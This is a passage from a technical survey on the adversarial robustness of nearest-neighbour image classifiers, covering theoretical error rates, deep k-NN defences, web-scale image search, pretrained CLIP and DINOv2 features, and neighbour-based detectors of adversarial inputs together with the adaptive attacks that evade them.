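Wider cells erase real detail, so the most robust classifier gives up some ordinary accuracy. Zhang and colleagues calculated the best possible rate under attack when the ordinary excess error must stay below a budget ε. Their result covers β up to 1 and αβ below 1. For budgets in a middle range, the attack term is

r · ε^(−(1−αβ)/(β(1+α))),

or r · ε^(−1/3) in the running example. The table sets ε to the best possible ordinary rate, with r = 0.01 and constants ignored.

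| Training examples | Best ordinary excess error | Attack term with no budget | Attack term if ordinary accuracy must be optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 1 million | 0.006 | 0.032 | 0.056 |
| 100 million | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.100 |

The classifier in the last column becomes less robust with more data. To stay optimal when there is no attacker, it has to keep narrower and narrower dips, and each dip adds decision boundary that an attacker can use. The term stops growing at r^(αβ), which is 0.1 here.

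The conflict can be mild when the attack weakens as the amount of data grows. In one dimension with r = n^(−1/2), the best rate under attack is n^(−3/8) without the budget and n^(−1/3) with it. Both rates shrink to zero, and at a million examples they differ by a factor of about 1.8. The theorem also concerns the worst distribution in the class. On a particular distribution, especially one with well-separated classes, the same classifier may be best for both purposes.

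### Nearest neighbours against weaker attacks

k-NN does achieve the best rate against two weaker kinds of perturbation, which Xing, Song and Cheng (2021) studied in *Predictive Power of Nearest Neighbors Algorithm under Random Perturbation*. One moves the input a distance r in a random direction. The other is a prescribed attack that uses the true η: it moves the input to the lowest value of η within r if η(x) is above one half, and to the highest value otherwise. Neither depends on the trained classifier, so neither can seek out accidental flaws in its boundary.

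With a suitable k, the excess error of k-NN is on the order of n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) or r^(β(1+α)), whichever is larger. For α = 1/2, β = 1 and r = 0.01, the second term, which comes from the attack, is 0.001, compared with 0.032 for a worst-case attack.

An input with η = 0.51 shows where the difference comes from. The Bayes-optimal classifier labels it positive and is wrong 49% of the time. A prescribed attack that makes the prediction negative raises the error to 51%, two points higher. A worst case attacker knows the true label and, if it can produce either prediction, always chooses the wrong one, which raises the error to 100%, 51 points above the original 49%. Optimality against prescribed attacks is therefore not evidence of optimality against worst-case attacks.

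Xing and colleagues also analysed 1-NN on training data relabelled by k-NN, a method related to the robust 1-NN. It gives each input the k-NN label of the nearest stored example, so it behaves like k-NN on an input moved by about n^(−1/d). Under their smoothness conditions, this shift makes it less accurate than k-NN in more than four dimensions, even without an attacker. On MNIST, its error stayed about 1.17 times that of k-NN as the training set grew to 4,096 images.

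### Fitting noisy labels exactly

Without an attacker, the exact-fitting version of k-NN described earlier can still learn at the best rate. Xing, Song and Cheng (2022) found in *Benefit of Interpolation in Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* that it even improves on ordinary k-NN if its weights depend only mildly on distance.

Fitting the training labels exactly makes a classifier vulnerable because an attacker can move an input onto a mislabelled example. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong at random and inputs are uniform on the unit square. With 10,000 training examples, about three lie within 0.01 of a typical input, and the chance that at least one of them is mislabelled is 27%. With 100,000 examples, the chance is 96%.

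Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, proved a general version of this for numerical predictions. For any method that fits noisy data exactly, the best possible squared error under attack has an extra term of order n · r^d, roughly the number of training examples within the attacker's reach. Once r is about n^(−1/d) or larger, the error no longer converges to zero. If r stays fixed as n grows, the error eventually increases without limit, which they call the curse of sample size. Higher dimensions raise this threshold for r because they spread the examples out. For 10,000 examples, the threshold is about 0.01 in two dimensions and 0.63 in 20.

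Except against extremely small attacks, fitting the data approximately rather than exactly avoids the problem only if the permitted misfit grows about as fast as √(log n). With Gaussian noise, the largest error in the sample grows at the same rate, so a method that allows this much misfit hardly interpolates at all.

In a simulation with 80 examples of a cubic curve, Peng and Yang increased r from 0 to 0.05. The median squared error of a local polynomial that does not interpolate rose from 0.072 to 0.158. The error of an interpolating version, which has the optimal rate at r = 0, rose from 0.093 to 0.827, and that of 1-NN, which also interpolates, rose from 0.534 to 0.959. The theorem covers only regression, but the calculation with mislabelled examples applies to any classifier that reproduces its training labels.

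### Learning from a restricted class

The amount of data needed is different when the goal is to match the best robust classifier in a fixed class. A standard measure of the class's size is its VC dimension V, the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that about (V + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough to come within ε of the lowest robust error in the class, with probability 1 − δ. This holds for any set of changes the attacker is permitted to make to the inputs, and learning without an attacker takes the same number of examples, up to a constant factor.

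Choosing the classifier with the lowest robust error on the training set can fail even for a class with V = 1. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead make this choice on many random subsets of the training set, including each example with probability one half, and combine the resulting classifiers by a vote. The exact method uses all 2ⁿ subsets, so the theorem shows that the data are sufficient but does not provide a practical algorithm.

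Robustness needs no extra data in this result partly because the benchmark already includes the errors that the attack makes unavoidable. The guarantee is also for the worst-case distribution, and earlier work found particular distributions on which robust learning does need more data. The guarantee does not extend to nearest-neighbour rules with an unlimited number of stored examples, because 1-NN can give any finite set of points any labels, which makes V infinite.

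## Voting among neighbours in a neural network's feature space

Pixel distance is a poor measure of what two photographs have in common. Shifting a photograph slightly sideways can change nearly every pixel, while photographs of different animals on the same lawn may have similar values almost everywhere. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) note in *ASK* that k-NN on raw pixels is inaccurate on both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

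A neural network provides other ways to measure the distance between images. Each layer turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and training tends to bring images of the same class together in the later layers. Deep k-NN uses these features to find an image's neighbours and can be about as accurate as the network itself.

The guarantees for k-NN on raw inputs do not carry over to feature space, because a small change to an image can move its features a long way. If the network stretches distances by at most a factor L, dividing the triangle-inequality bound for 1-NN by L gives a valid bound in pixel space, but in an ordinary network L can be so large that this bound is close to zero. The exact attacks also fail, because the flat boundaries between cells in feature space correspond to curved surfaces in pixel space, which linear and quadratic programs cannot describe.

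Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, measured how much neural networks stretch tiny changes to MNIST images when mapping them to features. The largest stretch averaged 26.2 in an ordinary network and 1.8 in one trained on ℓ₂ adversarial examples. These figures are only a rough guide, since doubling all the features doubles the stretch without changing any vote.

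They also trained a network with L at most 1, which makes the bound usable. The table gives their results for 1-NN on MNIST.

| Where 1-NN searches | Accuracy | Mean certified ℓ₂ radius | Share certified at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 96.8% | 0.96 | 81% |
| First layer | 97.0% | 0.86 | 80% |
| Third layer | 97.5% | 0.43 | 35% |
| Narrowest layer | 97.5% | 0.39 | 27% |

The features raised accuracy by less than one percentage point and reduced the certified radius by up to 59%. The network cannot stretch distances but can shrink them, and it moved the classes closer together at each layer. The certificates are also conservative, since an attack on the first-layer version needed changes averaging 1.82.

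### Deep k-NN and its credibility score

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, search every layer of an ordinary trained network and check whether the neighbours agree:

1. Record the features of all training images at each layer.
2. For a new input x, find the k = 75 training images with the most similar features at each layer, using the angle between feature vectors.
3. For each label j, count the neighbours at all layers whose label is not j. This count is the nonconformity α(x, j).
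4. Compute the same count for several hundred held-out images, using their true labels. This is the calibration set.
5. Let p_j(x) be the share of calibration images whose count is at least α(x, j). Predict the label with the largest p_j(x).

The largest p_j(x) is the prediction's credibility. It is low if the neighbours disagree more than they do for ordinary images. The method also outputs a confidence, which is 1 minus the second-largest p_j(x).

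Because of calibration, an input can receive low credibility even when nearly all its neighbours agree. In a later MNIST version with four layers, and therefore 300 neighbours, 98% agreement gave a credibility of only 0.275, because nearly three quarters of the calibration images had even fewer dissenting neighbours.

Papernot and McDaniel tested deep k-NN on MNIST, SVHN and a set of traffic signs. Each cell gives the accuracy of the network alone, then the accuracy of deep k-NN.

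| Data set | Unchanged images | One-step gradient attack | Iterated gradient attack | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2%; 99.1% | 27.1%; 54.9% | 0.7%; 16.8% | 0.7%; 94.4% |
| SVHN | 90.6%; 90.9% | 9.3%; 28.6% | 4.7%; 17.9% | 4.7%; 80.5% |
| Traffic signs | 93.4%; 93.6% | 12.3%; 22.3% | 6.5%; 13.6% | 3.0%; 74.5% |

All three attacks targeted the network without accounting for the vote. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest ℓ₂ change that fools the network, so its images lie just across the network's boundary, where most neighbours may still have the right label. The last column is therefore weak evidence of how the vote would hold up against an attack designed to change the neighbours.

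Papernot and McDaniel also tried an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. It changed an image until its first-layer features resembled those of an image from another class. They expected that an attacker would have to fool the first layer, and that doing so would require visible changes. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images with ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, and on 70.0% of SVHN images with changes of up to 0.1. Many of the successful images were ambiguous or looked like the wrong digit.

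### Attacking all layers together

An attacker can fool deep k-NN even when most first-layer neighbours have the right label, because the classifier adds up the disagreement across layers and the later layers can outweigh the first. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, exploited this by applying their gradient attack on neighbour distances to all layers at once. In the example they show, most first-layer neighbours keep the right label while nearly all last-layer neighbours have the wrong one.

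The table gives the accuracy of deep k-NN on MNIST under both adaptive attacks. Without an attack it was 98.8%.

| Limit on the change | First-layer attack | All-layer attack |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ of 0.2 | 88.9% | 17.4% |
| ℓ₂ of about 3.5 | 50.0% | 0.6% |
| No fixed limit, small ℓ₂ changes preferred | 16.0% (mean change 3.46) | 0% (mean change 2.16) |

The all-layer attack reduced accuracy to zero at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. The first-layer attack had originally succeeded on a fifth of the images at the same limit.

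Rejecting every input with a credibility below 0.1 caught many of these images but lowered accuracy on unchanged digits to 91.2%. Even then, 28% of the adversarial images at 0.2 and 43% of those at 0.3 still passed, although the attack was not designed to raise credibility.

Sitawarin and Wagner made that attempt in 2020 with their stronger attack. Just changing the prediction took a mean ℓ₂ change of 1.75. Getting at least about 98% of the neighbours to agree on the wrong label took 3.39, and unanimity took 4.03. Changes of this size are clearly visible and contain features of the wrong digit, so they considered credibility a potentially good filter for ℓ₂ attacks on MNIST, unless someone finds a better attack. However, the filter would have to be strict. Credibility is a rank among ordinary images, so a threshold just above 0.275 would reject roughly a quarter of legitimate inputs.

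### Combining the vote with robust features

Since the vote inherits the weaknesses of its features, Sitawarin and Wagner proposed training the network on adversarial examples first, then replacing its final layer with a 75-neighbour vote. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ₂ attacks, the gain looked large:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Mean attack distance | Accuracy at ℓ₂ of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 93.0% | 0.21 | 0.2% |
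| Ordinary features with k-NN | 93.0% | 0.14 | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained network | 80.5% | 1.24 | 49.2% |
| Adversarially trained features with k-NN | 79.5% | 2.30 | 63.7% |

The vote made ordinary features slightly less robust, so any benefit depended on the adversarial training. The result in the last row also depends on a version of the 2019 gradient attack, which could fail badly. On MNIST features trained against ℓ∞ changes, this attack was poor at finding adversarial examples, while a much slower attack that used only predicted labels found them at a mean distance of about 2.0.

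The 2020 attack was a stricter test on MNIST. Sitawarin and Wagner compared several neighbour-based defences with the networks that supplied their features, and they attacked the networks with the Carlini–Wagner attack. The figures are mean ℓ₂ distances for 100 images.

| Classifier | Accuracy | 2019 attack | 2020 attack | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 98.8% | – | – | 1.40 |
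| with deep k-NN | 98.8% | 1.99 | 1.75 | – |
| with k-NN on one layer | 99.1% | 2.10 | 1.52 | – |
| with the image-search defence described below | 98.4% | 2.01 | 1.26 | – |
| Adversarially trained network | 96.5% | – | – | 2.83 |
| with deep k-NN | 97.7% | 2.68 | 2.46 | – |
| with k-NN on one layer | 98.7% | 2.93 | 2.30 | – |
| with the image-search defence | 96.8% | 2.70 | 2.40 | – |

On ordinary features, two of the three defences were more robust than the network, by 9% and 25%. On adversarially trained features, all three were 13% to 19% less robust than the network that produced the features, though slightly more accurate on unchanged images. Under the older attack, the one-layer version had appeared more robust than the adversarially trained network.

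These results make the CIFAR-10 gain doubtful but do not refute it. The stronger attack reduced the distance for the one-layer MNIST version by 22%, but the CIFAR-10 distance would have to fall by 46% to erase the gain. The 2020 experiments did not include CIFAR-10.

### Searching billions of images

A larger database might supply better neighbours. Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*, assumed that an attack moves an image away from anything a camera could have produced, and that real photographs nearby would reveal its class. Their method finds the 50 closest images in a database, classifies those instead of the input, and averages the predictions, giving more weight to confident ones. The neighbours need no human labels, so the database can be enormous.

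They tested this on ImageNet with changes whose ℓ₂ norm was 6% of the image's. The attacker built the images against either the same network or a different one, and in neither case knew about the search.

| Database | Unchanged images | Attack built on the same network | Attack built on another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 76.1% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| 1.3 million ImageNet training images | 47.1% | 28.6% | 31.2% |
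| 100 million Flickr images | 61.3% | 30.9% | 39.5% |
| 1 billion images with relevant hashtags | 68.1% | 46.2% | 58.7% |
| 50 billion unselected images | 67.6% | 42.7% | 49.1% |

For databases built the same way, each doubling in size raised accuracy by a roughly constant number of percentage points. Choosing images by hashtag added 1 to 4 points compared with other databases of the same size. The 50-billion-image database did worse than the best database partly because storage limits required more compressed features. Features from earlier layers lost less accuracy as attacks grew stronger, but they were less accurate to begin with.

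An attacker who knows the defence can push the image's features away from those of its current neighbours. When the attacker had access to the network and the same billion images, the defence kept only limited robustness, and Dubey and colleagues say that their defences break in this setting. The defence held up better when the attacker's database was smaller or overlapped little with the defender's, so its strength comes largely from keeping the database secret. Sitawarin and Wagner attacked their own version on MNIST with full knowledge of it and found that the defence made the ordinary network easier to fool, though they caution that this does not settle how it would perform on ImageNet.

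### A soft k-NN loss for attack and training

The *ASK* method replaces the vote with a smooth quantity that can serve both attacker and defender. At a chosen layer, let S_c be the exponential of the average similarity between the input's features and those of K reference images from class c, after division by a small constant called the temperature. For an input with true label y, the loss is

L = −log( S_y / Σ_c S_c ).

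For example, if two classes have average similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 and the temperature is 0.03, the ratio S_y/S_c is about 28 and the loss is 0.035. As the gap between the two similarities closes, the loss rises smoothly to log 2 ≈ 0.69, so an attacker has a gradient to follow long before any neighbour changes.

Wang and colleagues attacked deep k-NN with K = 5 on a CIFAR-10 network that already had adversarial training, changing each colour value by up to 8 out of 255. Accuracy fell to 36.7% when the vote used one late layer. Two earlier attacks had left it at 50.5% and 50.8%, so those attacks had overstated robustness by about 14 points. An attack on two layers at once reduced accuracy to between 37% and 41%, whether the defender used one of them or both, so hiding which layers vote helped little. All 50 nearest neighbours had the right label for 87% of the images that survived, compared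 with 23% of the images that the attack defeated.

As a defence, they added a version of the same loss to adversarial training to keep the features of attacked images close to those of their own class.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Neighbour vote, soft k-NN attack | Network's own prediction, gradient attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 36.7% | 31.7% |
| With the soft k-NN loss | 43.6% | 40.4% |

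The loss improved both kinds of prediction, so much of its benefit lies in the features. The vote scores 3 to 5 points higher than the network in each row, but the two columns use different attacks. The soft k-NN attack picks its reference images around the unchanged input. The 2020 attack on MNIST had become stronger partly by choosing such images again as the input moved. The vote's advantage may therefore reflect a weaker attack.

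### Pretrained features in 2025 and 2026

Neighbour methods now often use features from large pretrained models such as CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, and DINOv2, which learns from images alone. CLIP's standard classifier is itself a nearest-neighbour rule. It compares the image's features with those of a text description for each class and picks the class with the most similar description (*Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). *Retrieval Geometry Shapes Cache-Based Clip Adaptation* (2026) adds a memory of earlier test images with predicted labels and searches it using DINOv2 features.

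Better features for ordinary images have not made classifiers robust. In *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.1% to 0.0% when a ten-step attack can change each colour value by about 4 out of 255. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) reports a fall from 68.1% to 0.6% on ImageNet. An attacker may not need to know how the defender uses the features. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes image changes that target DINOv2's features and reduce performance on several tasks at once, though an attack tailored to one task harms that task more. Replacing text descriptions with stored images would not undo such a shift in the features.

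Adversarial fine-tuning only partly improves the features. In *Diversifying Counterattacks*, six versions of CLIP fine-tuned on a different data set kept between 2% and 16% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the same attack. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) found that robust fine-tuning also made distances between features agree better with human judgements of similarity, a side effect that favours neighbour search.

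The most direct recent test of neighbour search on frozen features is in anomaly detection, where the detector outputs a distance to stored normal examples rather than a vote. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) attacks a k-NN detector built on DINOv2 by training a small network to predict this distance and following the network's gradient. The paper's defence leaves DINOv2 unchanged and uses only the stored normal images. With four such images, the defence improved a standard detection score under attack by about 27% over the undefended detector, and the paper reports that it held under adaptive attack. This suggests that changes made after the feature extractor can add robustness. However, unlike a vote, the distance has a gradient almost everywhere, so an attacker could follow it directly and might do better than with a learned approximation.

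Neighbours can also help during training without being used in the final prediction. *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training* (2025) reports 49.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. This is 0.1 points above the best competing method in its comparison.

The strongest recent case for distance-based classification comes from a method that uses one or two reference points per class instead of stored neighbours. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) freezes the features of adversarially trained networks and replaces the final layer with one that measures the ℓ₂ distance to a prototype for each class. Each prototype combines a long-running average of the class's features with the average for the images in the current batch that the original layer assigns to that class.

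| Data set and limit | Networks tested | Change in accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 4 | +1.6 to +5.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 3 | +0.4 to +1.8 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 4 | +1.5 to +2.7 points |

On one ImageNet network, the gain depended on both using mixed prototypes and comparing them by distance. The full method raised accuracy under attack from 58.3% to 60.6%, while a plain ℓ₂ layer lowered it to 55.1%. Mixed prototypes compared by inner product gave 55.3%.

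Wang's evaluation uses adaptive attacks, but they are not equally strong against both classifiers. The new layer's output jumps whenever the original layer changes its assignment, which makes gradients unreliable. An early version that used only batch averages had looked robust for this reason alone. Wang therefore builds adversarial images against the original layer and a smooth approximation of the new one, tests them on the real classifier, and adds a random search that needs no gradients. The original networks have no such jumps, so gradient attacks work on them directly. That difference could explain a gain of one or two points, but it would be harder to explain the largest gain of 5.6 points this way. The largest gain also came with a loss of 2.5 points on unchanged images.

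## Detecting adversarial inputs by their neighbours

A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and flags likely adversarial inputs, so that the system can reject them or refer them to a person. Many researchers expected detection to be easier than robust classification because a detector does not have to recover the right label. Neighbour-based detectors, such as the credibility score of deep k-NN, rely on adversarial inputs having unusual neighbours in a neural network's feature space.

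### True and false alarms

The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags. Suppose a service receives a million images a day, of which 100 are adversarial, and its detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 95 adversarial images but also 49,995 normal ones, so only about one flagged image in 527 is adversarial. For half the flagged images to be adversarial, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01%.

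Lowering the threshold for an alarm raises both the detection rate and the false positive rate. Most papers therefore report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other. It equals the probability that the detector gives a random adversarial input a higher score than a random normal one, so guessing gives 50%. A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. If the scores of both groups followed normal distributions with the same spread, a detector with an AUC of 98.94% would catch only 57% of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The service would then get 57 real alarms a day and about 1,000 false ones.

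### Local intrinsic dimension as a score

The detector of Ma and colleagues uses local intrinsic dimension, which an earlier section discussed as a cause of vulnerability. They estimate it from the distances r₁ ≤ … ≤ r_k between an input and its k nearest neighbours:

estimate = −[ (1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ/r_k) ]⁻¹.

If the number of neighbours within distance r grows like r^ℓ, the average of ln(r_k/rᵢ) is about 1/ℓ, so the formula estimates ℓ by taking the reciprocal of that average. The estimate is high when the nearest neighbour is almost as far away as the k-th.

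For example, if four neighbours lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the logarithms of rᵢ/r₄ are −1.386, −0.693, −0.288 and 0. Their average is −0.592, so the estimate is 1.69. If an attacker then moves the input by 4 at right angles to the surface that contains the neighbours, the distances become 4.12, 4.47, 5 and 5.66 by Pythagoras. These distances are more alike, so the estimate rises to 5.93.

Ma and colleagues expect this kind of rise because an attacker can change every coordinate, which usually moves the input off the surface where the data lie. The neighbours of the changed input may also come from several classes, which together span more dimensions than one class does. The estimate differs from density because it stays the same when all distances are multiplied by a constant. In one of their illustrations, a normal and an adversarial point have the same average distance to their neighbours,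 but the estimate is 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

They train the detector as follows:

1. Take 100 normal images, and make an adversarial copy and a noisy copy of each. The random noise is as large as the adversarial change.
2. At every layer of the network, estimate the intrinsic dimension of each image from its nearest neighbours among the 100 normal images. They used 20 neighbours for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 30 for SVHN.
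3. Repeat this for further batches, then train a logistic regression on the estimates, one per layer, to separate adversarial images from normal and noisy ones.

The neighbourhoods are not very local. A random batch of 100 images from ten classes has only about ten from each class, so even a normal image's 20 nearest neighbours must include images from other classes. The score is therefore more a useful statistic than a measurement of the dimension around a point.

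The detector's AUC against the Carlini–Wagner attack was 99.24% on MNIST, 98.94% on CIFAR-10 and 97.60% on SVHN. One-step gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 were harder to detect, with an AUC of 82.38%. A detector trained only on those one-step attacks still reached an AUC of 93.32% against Carlini–Wagner images.

### Comparing neighbours with influential training examples

Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, compare two ways of finding the training examples that matter for a prediction. One is distance in feature space. The other is an influence function, which estimates how the network's loss on input x would change if training gave example z slightly more weight:

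I(z, x) = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives. The value is negative if z helps the prediction and positive if z harms it. The most helpful examples tend to be close neighbours when the image is normal and to lie further away when it is adversarial.

The detector has four steps:

1. Compute the influence of the training examples on the prediction for the input.
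2. Select the M most helpful and the M most harmful examples, with M between 10 and 500.
3. Find each selected example's distance from the input in feature space, and its rank among the input's neighbours.
4. Give these distances and ranks to a logistic regression trained on normal and adversarial images.

The table compares its AUC with those of the intrinsic-dimension score and a detector built from deep k-NN. Cohen and colleagues measured all three. Projected gradient descent is the iterated gradient attack described earlier.

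| Data set | Attack | Deep k-NN | Intrinsic dimension | Influence and neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 96.9% | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Projected gradient descent | 86.8% | 93.2% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Carlini–Wagner | 93.8% | 67.8% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Projected gradient descent | 73.8% | 73.7% | 96.6% |
| SVHN | Carlini–Wagner | 95.2% | 95.8% | 99.6% |
| SVHN | Projected gradient descent | 79.1% | 80.1% | 96.2% |

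Distances to the helpful examples provide most of the signal. In a test on CIFAR-10 with DeepFool, an attack that seeks the nearest decision boundary, they gave an AUC of 99.79% on their own, and adding the other three kinds of measurement raised it only to 99.82%. The method's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs, because every new input requires influence values for the whole training set. Cohen and colleagues therefore used a random 10,000 of the 49,000 training images to finish their tests.

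### Graphs of neighbours

Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph*, also use the distances between the neighbours themselves:

1. Store the features of a reference set of normal images, together with an adversarial copy of each.
2. Collect the input's five nearest neighbours in this set, then the five nearest neighbours of each of those.
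3. Link the input to every collected image, and link two collected images if their features are close enough. Training adjusts how the strength of a link depends on distance.
4. Pass the graph to a graph attention network, a neural network that combines information along the links and learns how much weight each neighbour deserves. It classifies the input as normal or adversarial.

When the detector was trained and tested on the same attack, its AUC on CIFAR-10 was 99.9% for one-step gradient attacks, 91.4% for projected gradient descent, 89.7% for Carlini–Wagner and 84.0% for AutoAttack. After training on Carlini–Wagner images alone, it scored 63.1% against projected gradient descent and 58.5% against AutoAttack, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The detector took about 1.5 seconds per image.

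In the same experiments, the intrinsic-dimension score had an AUC of only 55.6% against the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, where Ma and colleagues had found 98.94%. The two studies used different networks, and Abusnaina and colleagues used a version of the attack that limits ℓ∞ changes, with settings chosen to keep the changes small. A detector's AUC against an attack is therefore weak evidence of how well it detects the same attack with other settings.

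### Attacks designed to evade detection

None of the figures so far involve an attacker who tries to avoid detection. Ma and colleagues tested such an attack by adding the intrinsic-dimension score to the quantity that the Carlini–Wagner attack minimises. The attack failed on at least 95.7% of images in every data set, even with no limit on how much it could change each image.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) treats it as a warning sign when an attack fails despite having no limit on the size of the change. Such an attack can always succeed, if necessary by replacing the image, so a failure means that the search got stuck. The paper traces the problem to the input's neighbours, which change as the input moves. The gradient only shows how to change the distances to the current neighbours, so it often points the wrong way.

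They avoided the problem by ignoring the detector and continuing the attack past the decision boundary until the network was highly confident in the wrong label. On CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ changes of at most 0.015 (about 4 out of 255), the attack reduced the network's accuracy to 2%. The detector flagged 3% of these images, compared with 2% of unchanged ones, so it was barely better than flagging images at random.

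This is probably because the Carlini–Wagner attack normally stops just past the boundary, where an image has neighbours from both classes, while deeper inside the wrong class its neighbours look ordinary. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, also found that the score's usefulness depends on the attack's confidence, and that the score doesn't work on adversarial examples made for a different network. Ma and colleagues had presented the score as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a complete defence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) had already bypassed ten other detectors and concluded that the properties those detectors relied on were not intrinsic to adversarial examples.

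Later detectors have had weaker adaptive tests. Cohen and colleagues modified the Carlini–Wagner attack to keep the changed image close to the training examples that had been most helpful for the original image. Their detector's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 91.95% to 90.81%, and they concluded that it was robust. However, the detector relies on the examples that support the new, wrong prediction, so staying close to examples that support the right one does not help the attacker and may even make the prediction harder to change. The same attack left the intrinsic-dimension detector with an accuracy of 89.74%, although Athalye and colleagues had already shown how to evade it. These high accuracies therefore reflect the weakness of the attack more than the robustness of either detector.

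In their adaptive attack, Abusnaina and colleagues pushed each image away from the adversarial examples in its graph and rebuilt the graph after every step. The detector's AUC was 84.4% on CIFAR-10 and 86.5% on ImageNet. The ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack had given 86.1% on ImageNet, so the adaptive version was no better at avoiding detection there. It also did not use the graph network's output, which an attacker needs to change. In both studies, the attacker knew the method but not the detector's trained parameters.

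### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, offers a way to judge such results without finding a better attack. Suppose a detector and its classifier work together as one system that outputs either a label or a rejection. The system is robust on an input x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every point within ε of x. Tramèr proves that any such system can serve as a classifier that is robust at ε/2 and never rejects:

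1. Run the system on the input, and if it outputs a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search for any point within ε/2 that it does not reject, and use the label of that point.

To see why this works, let x be a normal input on which the system is robust within distance ε, and suppose the attacker moves it by at most ε/2 to x̂. The search always finds a point, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. Any point the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, and so within ε of x. The system is robust at that distance and accepts the point, so the label is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

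The new classifier has to search for a point that the detector accepts. When the system contains a neural network, this search is a non-convex optimisation problem that may take far too long to solve, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical classifier. But the new classifier needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a shortage of data, rather than of computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers. If so, a detector that implies a far better classifier than any known one is probably less robust than it appears in tests.

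Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers much more robust than the best known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector reported 75% robust accuracy at an ℓ₂ distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45, compared with 30% for the best known classifier. An entry that appears to be the intrinsic-dimension detector implies 99% on MNIST at an ℓ₂ distance of 2.1, compared with 72% for the best classifier. Detection and classification results matched closely for methods with mathematical guarantees. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

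This tests plausibility but cannot refute a claim, since slow classifiers might turn out to be much more robust than fast ones. It also requires error rates at a stated attack size. Abusnaina and colleagues report only an AUC for most of their tests, and an AUC alone gives no useful bound.

The theorem has a converse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a detector for attacks of size ε if it rejects every input whose predicted label changes somewhere within ε/2. For neural networks, this check again requires a hard search, but for 1-NN on raw inputs it only requires computing the robustness radius, which the exact methods described earlier can do. 1-NN's astuteness of 72.94% on MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 would become the detector's robust accuracy at 0.2, but the detector would also reject or mislabel the other 27% of unchanged images.

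### Detectors built on pretrained features

Recent detectors also use the features of large pretrained models. *GeoDetect* (2026) applies geometric scores to the features of vision-language models, on the grounds that adversarial images lie off the surface that normal images occupy in feature space. *GradID* (2025) measures the intrinsic dimension of a network's parameter gradients instead of its features. Neither detector has been shown to withstand an adaptive attack.

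In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) used text descriptions instead of neighbours to detect attacks. Their detector measures how closely CLIP's features for an image match ten descriptions, such as an image "with corrupted pixels". They had first tried scoring an image by how far its features were from the place where attacks tend to move them. On Tiny-ImageNet, this score had an AUC of 93.9% against one-step gradient attacks but 66.3% against Carlini–Wagner. The attacks they tested target only the image classifier, so the results do not show how well detection works against an attacker who also tries to fool CLIP.

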